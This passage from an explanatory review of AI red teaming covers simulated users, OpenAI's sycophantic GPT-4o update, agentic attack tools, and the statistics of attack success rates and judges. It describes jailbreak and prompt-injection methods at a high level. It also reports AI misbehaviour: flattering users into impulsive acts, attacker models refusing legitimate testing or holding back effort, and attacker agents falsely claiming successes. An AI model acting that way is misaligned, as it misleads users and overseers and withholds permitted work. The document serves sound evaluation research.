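Researchers have therefore begun to use language models to play the users. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) simulates users with different levels of distress, with and without delusional beliefs. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) simulates users who each combine a condition with a way of using the chatbot, such as a lonely user with depression who gradually comes to depend on the chatbot for emotional support. It also includes simulated control users. A researcher can send the same simulated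 user to every chatbot, or change only the level of distress, and repeat the conversation as often as the budget allows, with more consistency than any human team could achieve.

The method still relies on human experts, but in a different role. For *Lost in Delusion*, two co-authors with doctoral training in clinical psychology independently rated a sample of the simulated messages for distress and delusional content, seeing each message without the conversation around it. Their ratings can therefore show that individual messages are realistic, but not that a real person would move from one to the next in the same way, or come back every night for a month. Simulated users are a promising way to measure known patterns, but researchers still need real conversations, and people who can recognise what is wrong with them, to discover new ones.

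### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it four days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains how the update had passed review.

OpenAI had three relevant kinds of evidence before the launch. Its offline evaluations, which run the model on prepared datasets, "generally looked good", including those that tested behaviour. The small share of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Experienced model designers had also talked to the model, in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks", and some reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. The designers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were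 more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had no pre-launch evaluation for sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

The company therefore had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because a few experts felt uneasy. It launched the update, mainly because trial users had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call". The A/B test was a particularly poor guide because it measured whether users liked a model that OpenAI had, in effect, partly trained to please them. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI says can favour agreeable answers.

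Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, thinks the biggest mistake was putting the automated evaluations and A/B tests ahead of the human checks. The episode supports the claim that people can sense a problem that nobody has written a test for, though the testers couldn't say what the problem was. They also weren't red teaming in the usual sense. OpenAI lists red teaming as a separate step, which it uses for frontier models and risky new products.

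The testers' unease may also look more predictive in hindsight than it was, because OpenAI doesn't say how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be fine. Suppose they object to 80% of bad updates and 40% of good ones. An objection would then only double the odds that an update is bad, and a company that acted on every objection would delay 40% of its good updates. The newsletter Interconnects similarly notes, from the developer's side, that odd models are common, that it is hard to pin down what is wrong with them, and that relying on qualitative judgements "feels risky".

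OpenAI nevertheless changed its process to give testers' judgments more weight. It committed to blocking launches on the basis of qualitative signals even when A/B results look good, and began adding sycophancy evaluations to its pre-launch checks. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it also promised more ways for users to try models before release. The new evaluations should catch the same problem next time without relying on testers' impressions, but somebody had to notice the problem before OpenAI could add them.

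### Different teams, different failures

The results of human red teaming do depend on the team and its instructions, as critics say. Kim and colleagues gave their participants a card with six suggested strategies, and one of these, role-play, appeared in 37 of the 82 attacks. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 practitioners who create or use red-teaming datasets. Their academic backgrounds influenced whether they saw the task as exploring a system or classifying its outputs. Their ideas of risk also led them to overlook the context of use, the type of interaction and who the user was.

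Supporters can reply that organisers should choose red teamers to suit the risk. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which members of a stereotyped group rated the same conversations as more harmful than outsiders did. Members of such a group are probably better judges of whether a response demeans it.

This reply is reasonable, but it creates a problem when the same people look for failures and judge them. Kim's participants rated their own attacks, counting 52 of the 82 as successful and 14 as ambiguous. Those who were more sensitive to bias reported more successes (a correlation of 0.49). They may have been better at finding bias or quicker to call a response biased.

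Separate annotators help to distinguish these explanations, but they also disagree. At the in-person Singapore event, they rejected 39% of the flags. In one borderline case, a man from the Indian state of Bihar was looking for a partner and the model suggested cities in Bihar, which the tester saw as regional bias. IMDA's report notes that many people in India look for a partner from a similar background, so penalising the model may be unwarranted. Some annotators wanted to replace the choice between "harmful" and "not harmful" with a sliding scale, which would record such doubts but not settle them.

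A broader criticism is that red teaming is too poorly defined to provide much assurance. Feffer and colleagues raised it in 2024 in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?*, which found that exercises differed in their purpose, in what they tested and in what happened to the results. *Organization Matters* (2025) suggests that the problem persists. It describes red teamers inside organisations who must deal with conflicting definitions of harm without enough guidance or user research.

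The criticism applies more to the label "red teaming" than to any particular exercise. A company that announces only that it has "red-teamed" a model has told the public very little. IMDA published its risk definition, its scoring rules and its instructions to testers and annotators, so outsiders can see the weaknesses in its figures. Publishing these details answers the charge that nobody knows what the testers did, though it doesn't make an exercise good.

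### Repeating a search

A second red team with the same brief may find different failures, and may conclude that a different model is safer. IMDA acknowledges that its 2024 results don't allow a direct comparison of models, because the testers sent different prompts to each one. This is a serious weakness for anyone who wants to rank models.

It matters less for an organisation that wants to find and fix failures, because the organisation can check each failure by replaying the tester's messages. It should replay them more than once, because identical prompts in the 2026 challenge sometimes leaked the hidden text and sometimes didn't. IMDA recommends repeated runs for this reason. If a prompt causes a leak 30% of the time, a single replay will miss it 70% of the time, while ten replays will all miss it only about 3% of the time. Repeated replays also produce a failure rate for that prompt,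 which the original search did not.

Long conversations are harder to replay. A tester's tenth message responds to the system's ninth answer, and if that answer changes, the old message may no longer make sense. A simulated user has an advantage over a fixed transcript here because it can respond to the new answer.

Comparing the findings of two independent teams can also help estimate how many failures both have missed. Ecologists use the same method to count animals. Suppose one team finds 20 distinct failures, another finds 15, and six appear on both lists. The second team has found six of the first team's 20, or 30%. If its 15 failures are also 30% of all failures, the total is about 50, and the two teams together have found 29. The true total is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the same easy failures. Even so, a small overlap suggests that the search is far from complete.

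### What the work costs

Human red teaming is expensive, and judging the results can cost more than producing them. IMDA calls annotation the most difficult part of its 2024 project. It needed annotators who knew each language and culture, then had to train them and check their work, and some struggled to finish on time. IMDA is now exploring ways to automate the testing, and planned to build a benchmark from the failures its testers found. If this works, it will spread the cost of one human exercise over many later tests.

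Red teaming can also harm testers' mental health. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) found little empirical research on their well-being, but pointed to the post-traumatic stress that some content moderators had developed. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) argues that repeatedly playing malicious people puts an additional strain on red teamers. It concludes that organisations should treat mental health support as a matter of workplace safety.

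Kim and colleagues have since measured the effect in their 20 participants, before and after 45 minutes of red teaming. Distress rose by 1.08 standard deviations of the individual changes, a large effect. Participants also became more conscious of the stigma against them. Their esteem for their own group fell, but their personal self-esteem didn't change significantly. Five of the 20 reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. One described a pounding heart and began to accept the chatbot's insults.

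The study had no control group, so some of the distress may have come from 45 minutes of demanding work rather than from the content. But the researchers screened out seven applicants who showed signs of trauma, so an organiser who skipped that step might see worse effects. They also monitored participants for distress, let them stop at any time with full pay, and provided a break, a debriefing and access to free counselling.

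Some participants didn't see the work as a burden. Fourteen wanted more than 45 minutes, and some felt empowered by helping to protect their own community from a stereotype. This is a reason to let people choose such work, with proper pay and safeguards, but a weaker reason to have them repeat the same attacks after every update once they have shown what the failure looks like.

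## The case for red teaming by AI agents

Like a script, an agent can rerun known attacks after every update, but it can also search for new ones as a human red teamer does. It can hold hundreds of conversations at once and keep a full log of each. It also reduces the hours people spend writing and reading abuse, though someone still has to review the results.

Agents also have a statistical advantage. If a whole adaptive campaign counts as one trial, as Kaur argues, a human red team will rarely provide more than a handful of trials, while an agent can start afresh as often as the budget allows. If the phone company's attacker had failed in all 50 of its campaigns, the company could have concluded, at 95% confidence, that such a campaign succeeds less than about 6% of the time. That figure would hold only for that attacker at that budget, and a clever person might still succeed.

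### How the loop works

Someone gives the agent a goal, such as obtaining a planted account number, and sets limits on what it may do. The agent chooses a strategy and tries it on the target. A judge decides whether the attempt succeeded. The agent stores the attempt and the verdict in its memory, revises its approach and tries again, until a stopping rule ends the campaign.

*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes an agent of this kind from the security firm Dreadnode. The operator types a goal in ordinary language. The agent picks from more than 45 attack methods, 450 ways of transforming a request and 130 scoring tools, then writes a program that carries out the attack. The operator can ask for a different method without restating the target or the goal. The agent logs every prompt, response and score, so a reviewer can trace a reported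 failure to the conversation behind it and overrule the score.

How to interpret the results depends on when the agent stops and whether it remembers earlier campaigns. An agent that stops at its first success gives a success rate by goal but only one example of each failure, while one that continues may find several routes to the same goal. An agent that carries lessons from one campaign to the next will probably attack better, but the campaigns are no longer independent trials, so the 6% bound above no longer applies.

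The limits on a red-teaming agent need to match the threat model. *GPT-Red* (2026), which describes a red-teaming agent that OpenAI trained, lists validity among the aims because real attackers can't control everything the target sees. An outsider who can email the phone company's agent can't normally edit its instructions. A red-teaming agent that edited them would report a failure that the outsider couldn't cause.

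### From writing questions to choosing methods

Early work on automation gave the attacking model a much smaller role. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had one model write questions for a chatbot and a classifier flag the offensive replies. Given only a short instruction to list questions to ask someone, the model wrote half a million. The chatbot replied offensively to 18,444 of them (3.7%). A human team could hardly have written so many questions, but the model wrote them without reacting to the chatbot's replies.

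Later methods, such as PAIR in 2023, showed the attacking model each response and asked it for a better attempt, but the attacks were still scripted. *RedAgent* (2024) added a memory of useful skills and let the agent choose strategies to suit the application. It succeeded more than 90% of the time with fewer than five queries on average, about half as many as the methods it was compared with. *RedAgent* also found that different models and goals had different weaknesses, which is a good reason to let an attacker choose its method.

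Repeated attempts can raise an agent's success rate even if it learns nothing between them. The agent in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) succeeded about 37% of the time at its first iteration, over 85% within three and nearly always after ten. If each iteration were a fresh attempt with a 37% chance of success, at least one of three would succeed about 75% of the time, and less often if some goals were harder than others. The agent did better than that, so it was probably learning from its failures. Repetition alone could produce a 99% success rate by ten iterations, so the final figure is little evidence of learning.

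### Three hours with Llama Scout

Dheekonda and his co-authors tried Dreadnode's agent on Llama 4 Scout, an open model from Meta. They gave the agent 68 goals involving harmful content or bias. It combined three attack methods with five ways of presenting a request, one of which left the request unchanged. Without the operator writing any code, the agent ran 674 attacks, made up of 7,727 trials, in about three hours and reported a success rate of 85%.

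The speed is impressive, at roughly one trial every 1.4 seconds, but the 85% success rate seems to count some refusals as successes. The system labelled 401 of the 674 attacks (59.5%) as jailbreaks, 20 as partial successes and 253 as refusals. The 85% matches the 573 attacks that scored at least 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Of these, 421 scored 0.5 or more, the same as the number of full and partial successes combined, so the other 152 appear to be refusals. The success rate is about 60% if only full jailbreaks count.

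The rates for the three attack methods are 100%, 100% and 96%, which can't average 85%, so they presumably count goals rather than attacks. All these figures come from one assessment, and *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* warns that an attack success rate from one session may not be reproducible in another.

The choice of models also limits what the study can show. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 served as both attacker and judge, so any failure to recognize certain harms could affect both the attacks and the scores. The target, Llama 4 Scout, came out in April 2025, and Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* points out that success against a mid-size open model reveals little about current frontier systems. Dheekonda and colleagues also acknowledge that a full assessment would take days rather than hours.

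The case study is mainly evidence that an agent can save labour. The attack methods already existed, and a person using them would presumably have got similar results. The agent chose, combined and ran them, but nobody checked whether it chose better than an expert, or even better than chance. The "weeks" in the paper's subtitle, "From Weeks to Hours", don't come from timing a human team on the same 68 goals. Dreadnode has compared people with automation in a separate study of its Crucible hacking challenges.

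Dheekonda told Help Net Security that skilled people still do better at long chains of reasoning, social engineering that depends heavily on context, and new kinds of attack. This admission is more persuasive because Dheekonda has a commercial interest in the agent, which operators can use only through Dreadnode's platform.

### Testing an agent from the outside

An agent with a broad goal such as "find failures" may spend its whole budget on one kind of failure. An evaluator can prevent this by starting with a taxonomy of risks and requiring tests for each type. Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2026) do this in *Black-Box Red Teaming of Agentic AI* for AI agents that they can observe only from outside. Their software needs a basic description of the target agent but no access to its code. All five authors work at Enkrypt AI, an AI security company.

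The taxonomy has seven domains: governance (including pursuit of the wrong objective), output quality, tool misuse, privacy, reliability, manipulative behaviour and access control. For each domain, the software varies and combines example requests, rejects scenarios that are too similar, and produces 120 scenarios of three to five turns each. The team discarded unrealistic scenarios and replaced any that failed to draw a worrying response from a baseline agent built on GPT-4 with strong safety instructions.

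Kumar and colleagues then tested a single-agent restaurant receptionist and a three-agent stock adviser, trying four different base models for each. GPT-4o judged every conversation against five to seven yes-or-no criteria. The score was the share of criteria the target violated, averaged over scenarios, with 10% extra weight for findings that a person confirmed.

| Domain | Restaurant receptionist | Stock adviser |
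|---|---|---|
| Governance | 56.25 | 56.25 |
| Privacy | 37.50 | 65.00 |
| Manipulative behaviour | 31.25 | 46.25 |
| Output quality | 26.25 | 42.50 |
| Reliability | 21.25 | 33.75 |
| Access control | 18.75 | 11.25 |
| Tool misuse | 15.00 | 28.75 |

These scores are not attack success rates, because a score of 50 could mean that the target broke half the criteria in every scenario or all of them in half the scenarios. They are also a poor guide to how often ordinary users would meet a failure, because the team had replaced the scenarios that the baseline agent handled well. One low score, an average of 11.25, is partly an error, because Kimi K2 crashed in the stock adviser's access control tests and received a zero. Without that zero, the average would be 15.

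The paper concludes that the design of an agent system matters more than the choice of base model. Two systems are too few to show this, especially as they differ in task, tools and framework as well as number of agents. One result is also evidence against the conclusion, because the stock adviser scored 85 on manipulative behaviour with GPT-4.1-nano but averaged only about 33 with the other three models.

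The software writes the scenarios before the run, so the result is closer to a customised benchmark, although Kumar and colleagues call the process automated red teaming. The taxonomy is still useful because it shows which risks the tests covered. An agent could use the same taxonomy to divide its budget between risks, then adapt its tests within each one.

### Attackers that refuse

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and a request to attack another system can look harmful. Dheekonda has seen the agent that runs Dreadnode's tests refuse legitimate work for this reason. Highly aligned models are especially likely to refuse to write attacks involving self-harm or weapons of mass destruction, so he used Kimi for the Llama study.

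Scripted attacks that rely on a language model have the same problem. In *Comparative Analysis of Automated Red Teaming in LLMs* (2026), Martignago, Pagliuso Neto and Miers used GPT-3.5-Turbo to rewrite requests, but it sometimes refused. They tried the newer GPT-4o-mini, which refused much more often, so they went back to GPT-3.5-Turbo. If this pattern holds for other models, evaluators may have to choose between a more capable attacker model and one that refuses less often.

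An attacker model may also make a feeble attempt without refusing, which is harder to count than an open refusal. *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (2026) reports that models can accurately diagnose why an attack failed but still hold back from turning the diagnosis into a stronger attack. The researchers don't claim to know why. A target may then appear robust partly because the attacker held back. Their work suggests using separate model sessions to diagnose the failure and to write the next attack.

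Refusals by the attacking agent can greatly lower the reported success rate. Suppose the phone company's attacker had refused to begin 20 of its 50 campaigns and succeeded in eight of the rest. The company would report a success rate of 16%, although the attacker succeeded in 27% of the campaigns it carried out. Evaluators should report refusals separately and check transcripts for low-effort attempts before treating a low rate as evidence of safety.

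### Repetitive findings

An attacker that learns which kind of attack works may keep repeating it. In another experiment, Perez and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward the question-writing model for questions that drew offensive replies. The share of questions that drew such replies rose above 40%, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible". *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) describes this repetition as mode collapse, and adds that coarse risk categories can cause testers to miss rare failures.

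Perez and colleagues reduced the repetition by strengthening the penalty for drifting away from the original model's writing. The questions then became about as difficult and diverse as those written by paid human adversaries. However, about 36% of the human questions were themselves offensive, compared with at most 19% of the machine-written ones. The researchers concluded that the two approaches found different failures and complemented each other.

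Modern agents have more strategies to choose from, but their designers still have to reward variety. OpenAI lists diversity among its aims for GPT-Red. Kumar's team rejected scenarios whose wording was too similar, but differently worded scenarios can still expose the same flaw. Evaluators who want to know how much an agent has found should count distinct flaws as well as successful attacks.

### A judge inside the loop

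A judge's errors do more damage when an agent uses its verdicts to decide what to do next than they do in a fixed test. If the judge wrongly reports a success, the agent may stop early or use the rest of its budget on an approach that doesn't work. If the judge misses a real success, the agent may abandon a working approach.

Definitions of a successful attack can also be loose. *RedCodeAgent* (2025) tests agents that write software. On one benchmark, its judge counts incomplete malicious code as a successful attack. On another, a response counts as a success unless it contains a refusal phrase from a list, so an irrelevant answer would count as one.

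The attacker may be the least reliable judge of whether an attack succeeded. TechTalks' *Why the agent harness matters as much as the model* (2026) reports that the security company Lasso ran 1,000 attacks on simulated applications and checked the attackers' claims. The attackers claimed 303 successes, of which 155 were false, and missed 30 real ones. Relying on their claims would have produced a success rate of about 42% when the true rate was 25%. Evaluators can correct a rate for judge error only if they have measured the error, as Lasso did.

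Lasso's engineer recommends a separate judge and, where possible, a planted secret that a program can find by exact match. The phone company's fake account numbers work this way. No such check exists for most harmful advice or manipulation, so agents' findings are easier to trust for data leaks than for harms that need interpretation.

### The attacker's harness

Lasso tested whether the harness around an attacker model changes the results. It ran five attacker models in two harnesses, the open-source deepagents and Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK. Each of the ten combinations attempted each of 20 missions five times, with the same instructions and targets.

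The two harnesses had similar average success rates, but individual models' rates could differ greatly between them. Kimi K2.6 succeeded 22 times in deepagents and once in the Claude harness. Its attacks averaged 14.3 turns in deepagents but only 1.0 in the Claude harness, because the software translating between Kimi and the Claude harness kept breaking the loop. An evaluator who used only the Claude harness might have mistaken these interrupted attacks for evidence that the targets could resist Kimi.

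The choice of harness had smaller or subtler effects on other models. *AI Agent Harnesses Can Change Red Teaming Results* (Underhill, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 did about equally well in both harnesses. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had similar overall success rates in both but succeeded at different kinds of attack. With GPT-5.4, a content filter blocked around 20 attacks from deepagents and none from the Claude harness on the same missions, apparently because the two harnesses formatted their requests differently.

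Lasso Security's *Automated AI Red Teaming* advertises a service that does such testing, so Lasso has a commercial reason to stress how complicated it is. But the broken loop is a technical fault, and an evaluator can look for similar faults by checking how many turns each attack lasted.

An attack's success also depends on the target's harness. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) tested attacks that tamper with an agent's file of standing instructions. These attacks succeeded 50.9% of the time on average across harnesses, but 77.8% of the time on the OpenClaw harness and 85.6% on Nanobot. A result for a model in one harness may therefore not hold for a product that runs the same model in another.

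### What a finding costs

Martignago and colleagues compared the costs of three scripted attacks built by other researchers. They tested the attacks on Llama 3.1 8B, an older and fairly small model, using 18 goals. GPTFuzzer reworks 25 human-written templates and tries each new version on every goal. PAPILLON starts without templates and tailors its attempts to each goal. AttnGCG uses the target model's internal calculations to search for text that will make it comply.

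The last column of the table adds a hypothetical $2 an hour for the graphics processor, which all three methods needed because the target ran locally.

| Method | Goals achieved | Running time | API bill | API cost per goal achieved | Cost per goal achieved, with processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTFuzzer | 15 (83.33%) | 3.1 hours | $0.47 | $0.03 | $0.45 |
| PAPILLON | 4 (22.22%) | 5.8 hours | $2.70 | $0.68 | $3.57 |
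| AttnGCG | 1 (5.56%) | 6.4 hours | None | None | $12.86 |

PAPILLON has the second-highest ASR but the highest API bill. AttnGCG has the lowest ASR and the lowest API bill, but it is by far the most expensive per success once the cost of the processor is included. A team might reasonably ignore that cost if it already owns a suitable processor, but not if it rents one.

The ranking by ASR is uncertain. With 18 goals, the gap between four successes and one could easily be due to chance. GPTFuzzer's lead is too large to be due to chance, but the scoring favoured it because the final judge could examine many of its successful attempts for each goal and only the best one from PAPILLON. Nobody checked that judge against human ratings. PAPILLON's creators had found the opposite ranking in their own tests. GPTFuzzer also benefited from templates that people had already written, and its $0.47 figure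 doesn't include their labour.

People also have to review the findings after the attack. If a reviewer spent five minutes on each of Dreadnode's 573 findings, the review would take about 48 hours, or 16 times as long as the test. Help Net Security expects triage, or deciding which findings reflect a real risk in a particular product, to become the valuable skill. A reviewer could start with the highest-scoring finding for each of the 68 goals, which would take less than six hours, and then check the rest for different flaws.

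## The case that most comparisons of tools are not valid

Comparing success rates doesn't help the phone company choose between the customised suite and the AI attacker, because the result depends on what counts as one attempt. The company's agent leaked data in 2% of the suite's scenarios, and the attacker succeeded in 16% of its campaigns, which makes the attacker look eight times as effective. But each campaign allowed up to 200 messages. If the failed campaigns used all of theirs, the attacker succeeded less than once per 1,000 messages, which makes it look less than a twentieth as effective as the suite.

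Chouldechova and colleagues argue that published comparisons are often flawed in this way. They focus on jailbreaks, where researchers report ASRs most often, but say the argument extends to other kinds of evaluation.

### What a success rate estimates

They start with a hypothetical medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on the standard one. These figures are indisputable as a description of the trial. But to call the new treatment better, researchers must generalise to future patients and decide that three-year survival matters more than side effects or cost. If the researchers had compared two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the standard one, adding more patients would not have made the comparison valid.

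An ASR is also an estimate of something beyond the test. Chouldechova and colleagues call this underlying quantity the attack success probability, α, and define it by three things:

- the success criteria, which state exactly what counts as an undesirable response
- a distribution of goals, which states what attackers want and how often they want each thing
- the attack conditions, including the attacker's access, information and resources, and the number of tries

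Testers can't observe α directly, so they use a judge in place of the success criteria and a list of requests in place of the distribution of goals.

Two attack success rates (ASRs) can support a claim about which system is safer, or which attack is better, if they meet two conditions. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that the two underlying quantities are worth comparing. Two-year and three-year survival rates, for example, are not. The second is measurement validity, which means that each ASR accurately measures its underlying quantity. If either condition fails, a larger sample does not fix the problem. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter, now teaches the same distinction.

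An identical procedure is neither sufficient nor always necessary for a valid comparison. If a developer trains a new model on a benchmark's items, the benchmark no longer measures the same thing in the new model as in the old one. A test of toxic speech in Canada needs different items in English and French, but the results can be comparable if both versions use the same definition of toxic speech. This matters for comparing tools because a benchmark and a human red team can never follow the same procedure.

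### 392 tries against one

One of the paper's main examples is a study by Huang and colleagues, who compared their own jailbreak method, Generation Exploitation, with an earlier one, GCG. On Llama 2 13B Chat, they reported attack success rates of 89% for their method and 31% for GCG. However, their method generated 392 responses to each request, eight from each of 49 model settings, and picked the most promising one for the judge, while GCG got only one response. An attack with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer comparison would also give GCG 392 tries, using the attack texts it had generated during its search.

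They then tested whether the settings, which control how randomly a model picks its next word, mattered at all. They drew 49 responses to each of the same 100 harmful requests under each setting, including two settings with more randomness than the original study had used. On the 13B model, the chance that a single response was harmful stayed at about 20% except at the highest levels of randomness. The chance of at least one harmful response in 49 rose much more steadily as randomness increased.

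With more randomness, many requests that had often succeeded did so less often, while others went from almost never succeeding to succeeding occasionally, so the average barely changed but more requests succeeded at least once. This explanation fits the smaller 7B model less well, since its single-response rate also rose with randomness.

Chouldechova and colleagues also question whether elaborate jailbreaks work better than repeating a plain request. Chu and colleagues tested 17 jailbreak methods with about 50 tries per request, but gave the plain requests only one try. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, at high randomness. For 83% of the requests, at least one response was judged harmful. The best of the 17 methods scored 88% on that model, and many scored below 60%. This comparison is only rough by the paper's own standards, because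 the two teams used different judges. It is still a good reason to ask anyone announcing a new attack how well plain requests do with the same number of tries.

### The arithmetic of repeats

If an attempt succeeds with probability *p* and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

With *p* = 5% and *K* = 25, this is 72%. The attack hasn't improved, and the target hasn't got worse.

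This formula assumes that every goal is equally hard. Suppose half the goals succeed 10% of the time and the other half never do. The average single-attempt ASR is still 5%, but after 25 attempts the ASR is only 46%, and it can never exceed 50%. Two attacks with the same published single-attempt ASR can therefore pose very different threats to a target that faces persistent attackers.

The ranking of two attacks can also reverse as the number of attempts grows. An attack that succeeds 20% of the time on half the goals and never on the rest has a single-attempt ASR of 10%, twice that of an attack that succeeds 5% of the time on every goal. After 25 attempts per goal, the first attack has succeeded on 50% of the goals and the second on 72%.

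*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports such a reversal in real attacks on GPT-4.1-mini. A simple method that makes random changes to the text of a request did worse on the first attempt than a model trained to write attacks, but had overtaken the trained model by the 15th. By 1,000 attempts, the simple method had succeeded on 93% of goals and the trained model on 75%.

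Few evaluators can afford 1,000 attempts at every goal. Feng and colleagues therefore estimate how the chance of success varies between goals and use this to extrapolate. If *n* is the number of attempts made per goal and *N* the number of interest, their formula is approximately:

1 − ASR(*N*) = (1 − ASR(*n*)) × (*n*/*N*)^α

Here α is a number fitted to the spread of success rates across goals, not the success probability above. When attacks almost never succeed on many of the goals, α is small and the ASR rises slowly with more attempts. For example, with an ASR of 60% after 100 attempts and α = 0.4, the formula predicts 84% after 1,000. Across 12 combinations of attack, target and judge, predictions from 100 attempts differed from the measured ASR at 1,000 by an average of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method that treated each goal's observed success rate as its true rate had an average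 error of 12.04 points.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, so it suits a script that repeats itself but not a person or agent who learns from each failure. To learn how such an attacker does with a larger budget, an evaluator has to run the longer campaign.

The usual rule counts a goal as achieved if any attempt succeeds. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts it only if all *k* attempts succeed, which measures how reliable an attack is, and the ASR falls as *k* increases. An attack with a 5% chance of success per attempt would score 72% over 25 attempts under the usual rule and practically zero under the stricter one. The usual rule makes sense when a single leak does the damage, and the stricter one when an attacker needs a method that works every time.

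Even a plain count can leave the unit unclear. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported four harmful cases among 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but didn't report how many were harmful. Readers can calculate the share of prompts that produced a harmful response, but not the share of responses that were harmful, which is closer to what users experience.

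### Requests that break no rule

Measurements can be invalid before anyone attacks if the test requests don't match the goals they stand for. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests intended to violate the usage policies of major AI companies. In some categories, between 80% and 94% of the requests "succeeded" without any jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues found several requests that the policies don't forbid on any reasonable reading, such as a question about how adult websites charge for subscriptions.

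They checked the ten requests about political activities against the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. For one request, answering would clearly have broken the policy; seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. Many of the ten asked only whether the model could help with something, so a model that answered "yes, what do you need?" might count as jailbroken. Chu and colleagues had reported an ASR of over 80% in this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and concluded that the models were vulnerable despite OpenAI's ban.

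Comparisons between risks have a similar weakness. A model may fail more often on hate speech than on crime only because the test's designers wrote harder requests about hate speech. The rates would be comparable if both sets of requests came from real users in their natural proportions, but they would then measure how often the model fails in ordinary use, not how well it resists attack.

### What judge errors do to a rate

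A judge makes two kinds of mistake, and they push the ASR in opposite directions. The true-positive rate is the share of real successes that the judge counts as successes. The false-positive rate is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. If the true success rate is *p*, then on average:

reported rate = (true-positive rate × *p*) + (false-positive rate × (1 − *p*))

If 10% of attacks succeed and a judge detects 90% of those successes, a false-positive rate of 2% gives a reported success rate of about 11%. A false-positive rate of 15% gives about 23%, and most of the reported successes are false. False positives matter so much because there are nine failed attacks for every successful one.

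Using the same judge for both sides of a comparison doesn't solve this, because a judge may find one system's responses harder to classify than another's. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine two systems that each fail half the time. Promptfoo's *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers* gives the rates behind their example. The judge has a true-positive rate of 76% and a false-positive rate of 16% on the first system, and 90% and 30% on the second. It is right 80% of the time on both, but it reports an ASR of 46% for the first and 60% for the second.

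Changing the judge can reverse a ranking. In one study that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, an attack had an ASR of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge. With a judge based on ChatGPT, the ASR was 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet.

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared judges on 596 responses that people had labelled. For every 100 responses that people considered harmful, a classifier trained for the task flagged about 117 in total, including false alarms, while the least sensitive of three general chat models flagged about seven. Adding a refusal sentence before an otherwise unchanged harmful response reversed the chat models' verdicts between 39% and 88% of the time, so a target that opens with a refusal and then complies could look much safer than it is.

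A judge's false positives inflate ASR more when an attack gets more attempts per goal. Suppose a target never gives a harmful response and the judge has a false-positive rate of 2%. If the errors are independent, 25 attempts per goal will produce a reported ASR of about 40%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which collected human labels for 6,642 responses to five kinds of attack on four open models, includes a comparison that fits this pattern. The attack that relied most on repetition, with up to 10,000 tries per request, had the highest reported ASR but the lowest after the researchers removed the estimated share of false positives.

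The paper's broader claim, that judges do little better than a coin flip, needs more caution. People labelled only responses that one automated judge had flagged as harmful, so the sample left out the plain refusals that are easy to judge. The researchers also calculated accuracy on equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. Their correction removes false alarms but doesn't add back successful attacks that the judge missed. The study is better evidence that a judge's accuracy depends on the attack and the target. For plain requests, one judge correctly classified 45% of one model's responses and 58% of another's.

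Even the human labels depend on what counts as harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* counts a response as harmful if the model tries to comply, even when its instructions wouldn't work. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) counts a partly successful jailbreak as a success. An evaluator who counted only responses that criminals could use would report lower attack success rates from the same transcripts.

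An evaluator who knows a judge's error rates can correct for them. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 and that epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests:

true rate = (reported rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

If the judge labels 90% of real successes and 15% of failures as successes, and reports a success rate of 22.5%, the formula gives the true rate of 10%. The 90% and 15% figures are estimated from a sample of human labels, so *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a confidence interval to the corrected rate. The interval becomes very wide when the judge can barely distinguish successes from failures, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero.

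The correction can also mislead if the evaluator measures the judge's errors on only one tool's transcripts. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) analyses this problem. Suppose two tools both have a true success rate of 10%, but the judge's false-positive rate is 2% on one tool's transcripts and 15% on the other's. An evaluator who applies the 2% to both will get corrected rates of 10% and 23%.

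### Comparing tools fairly

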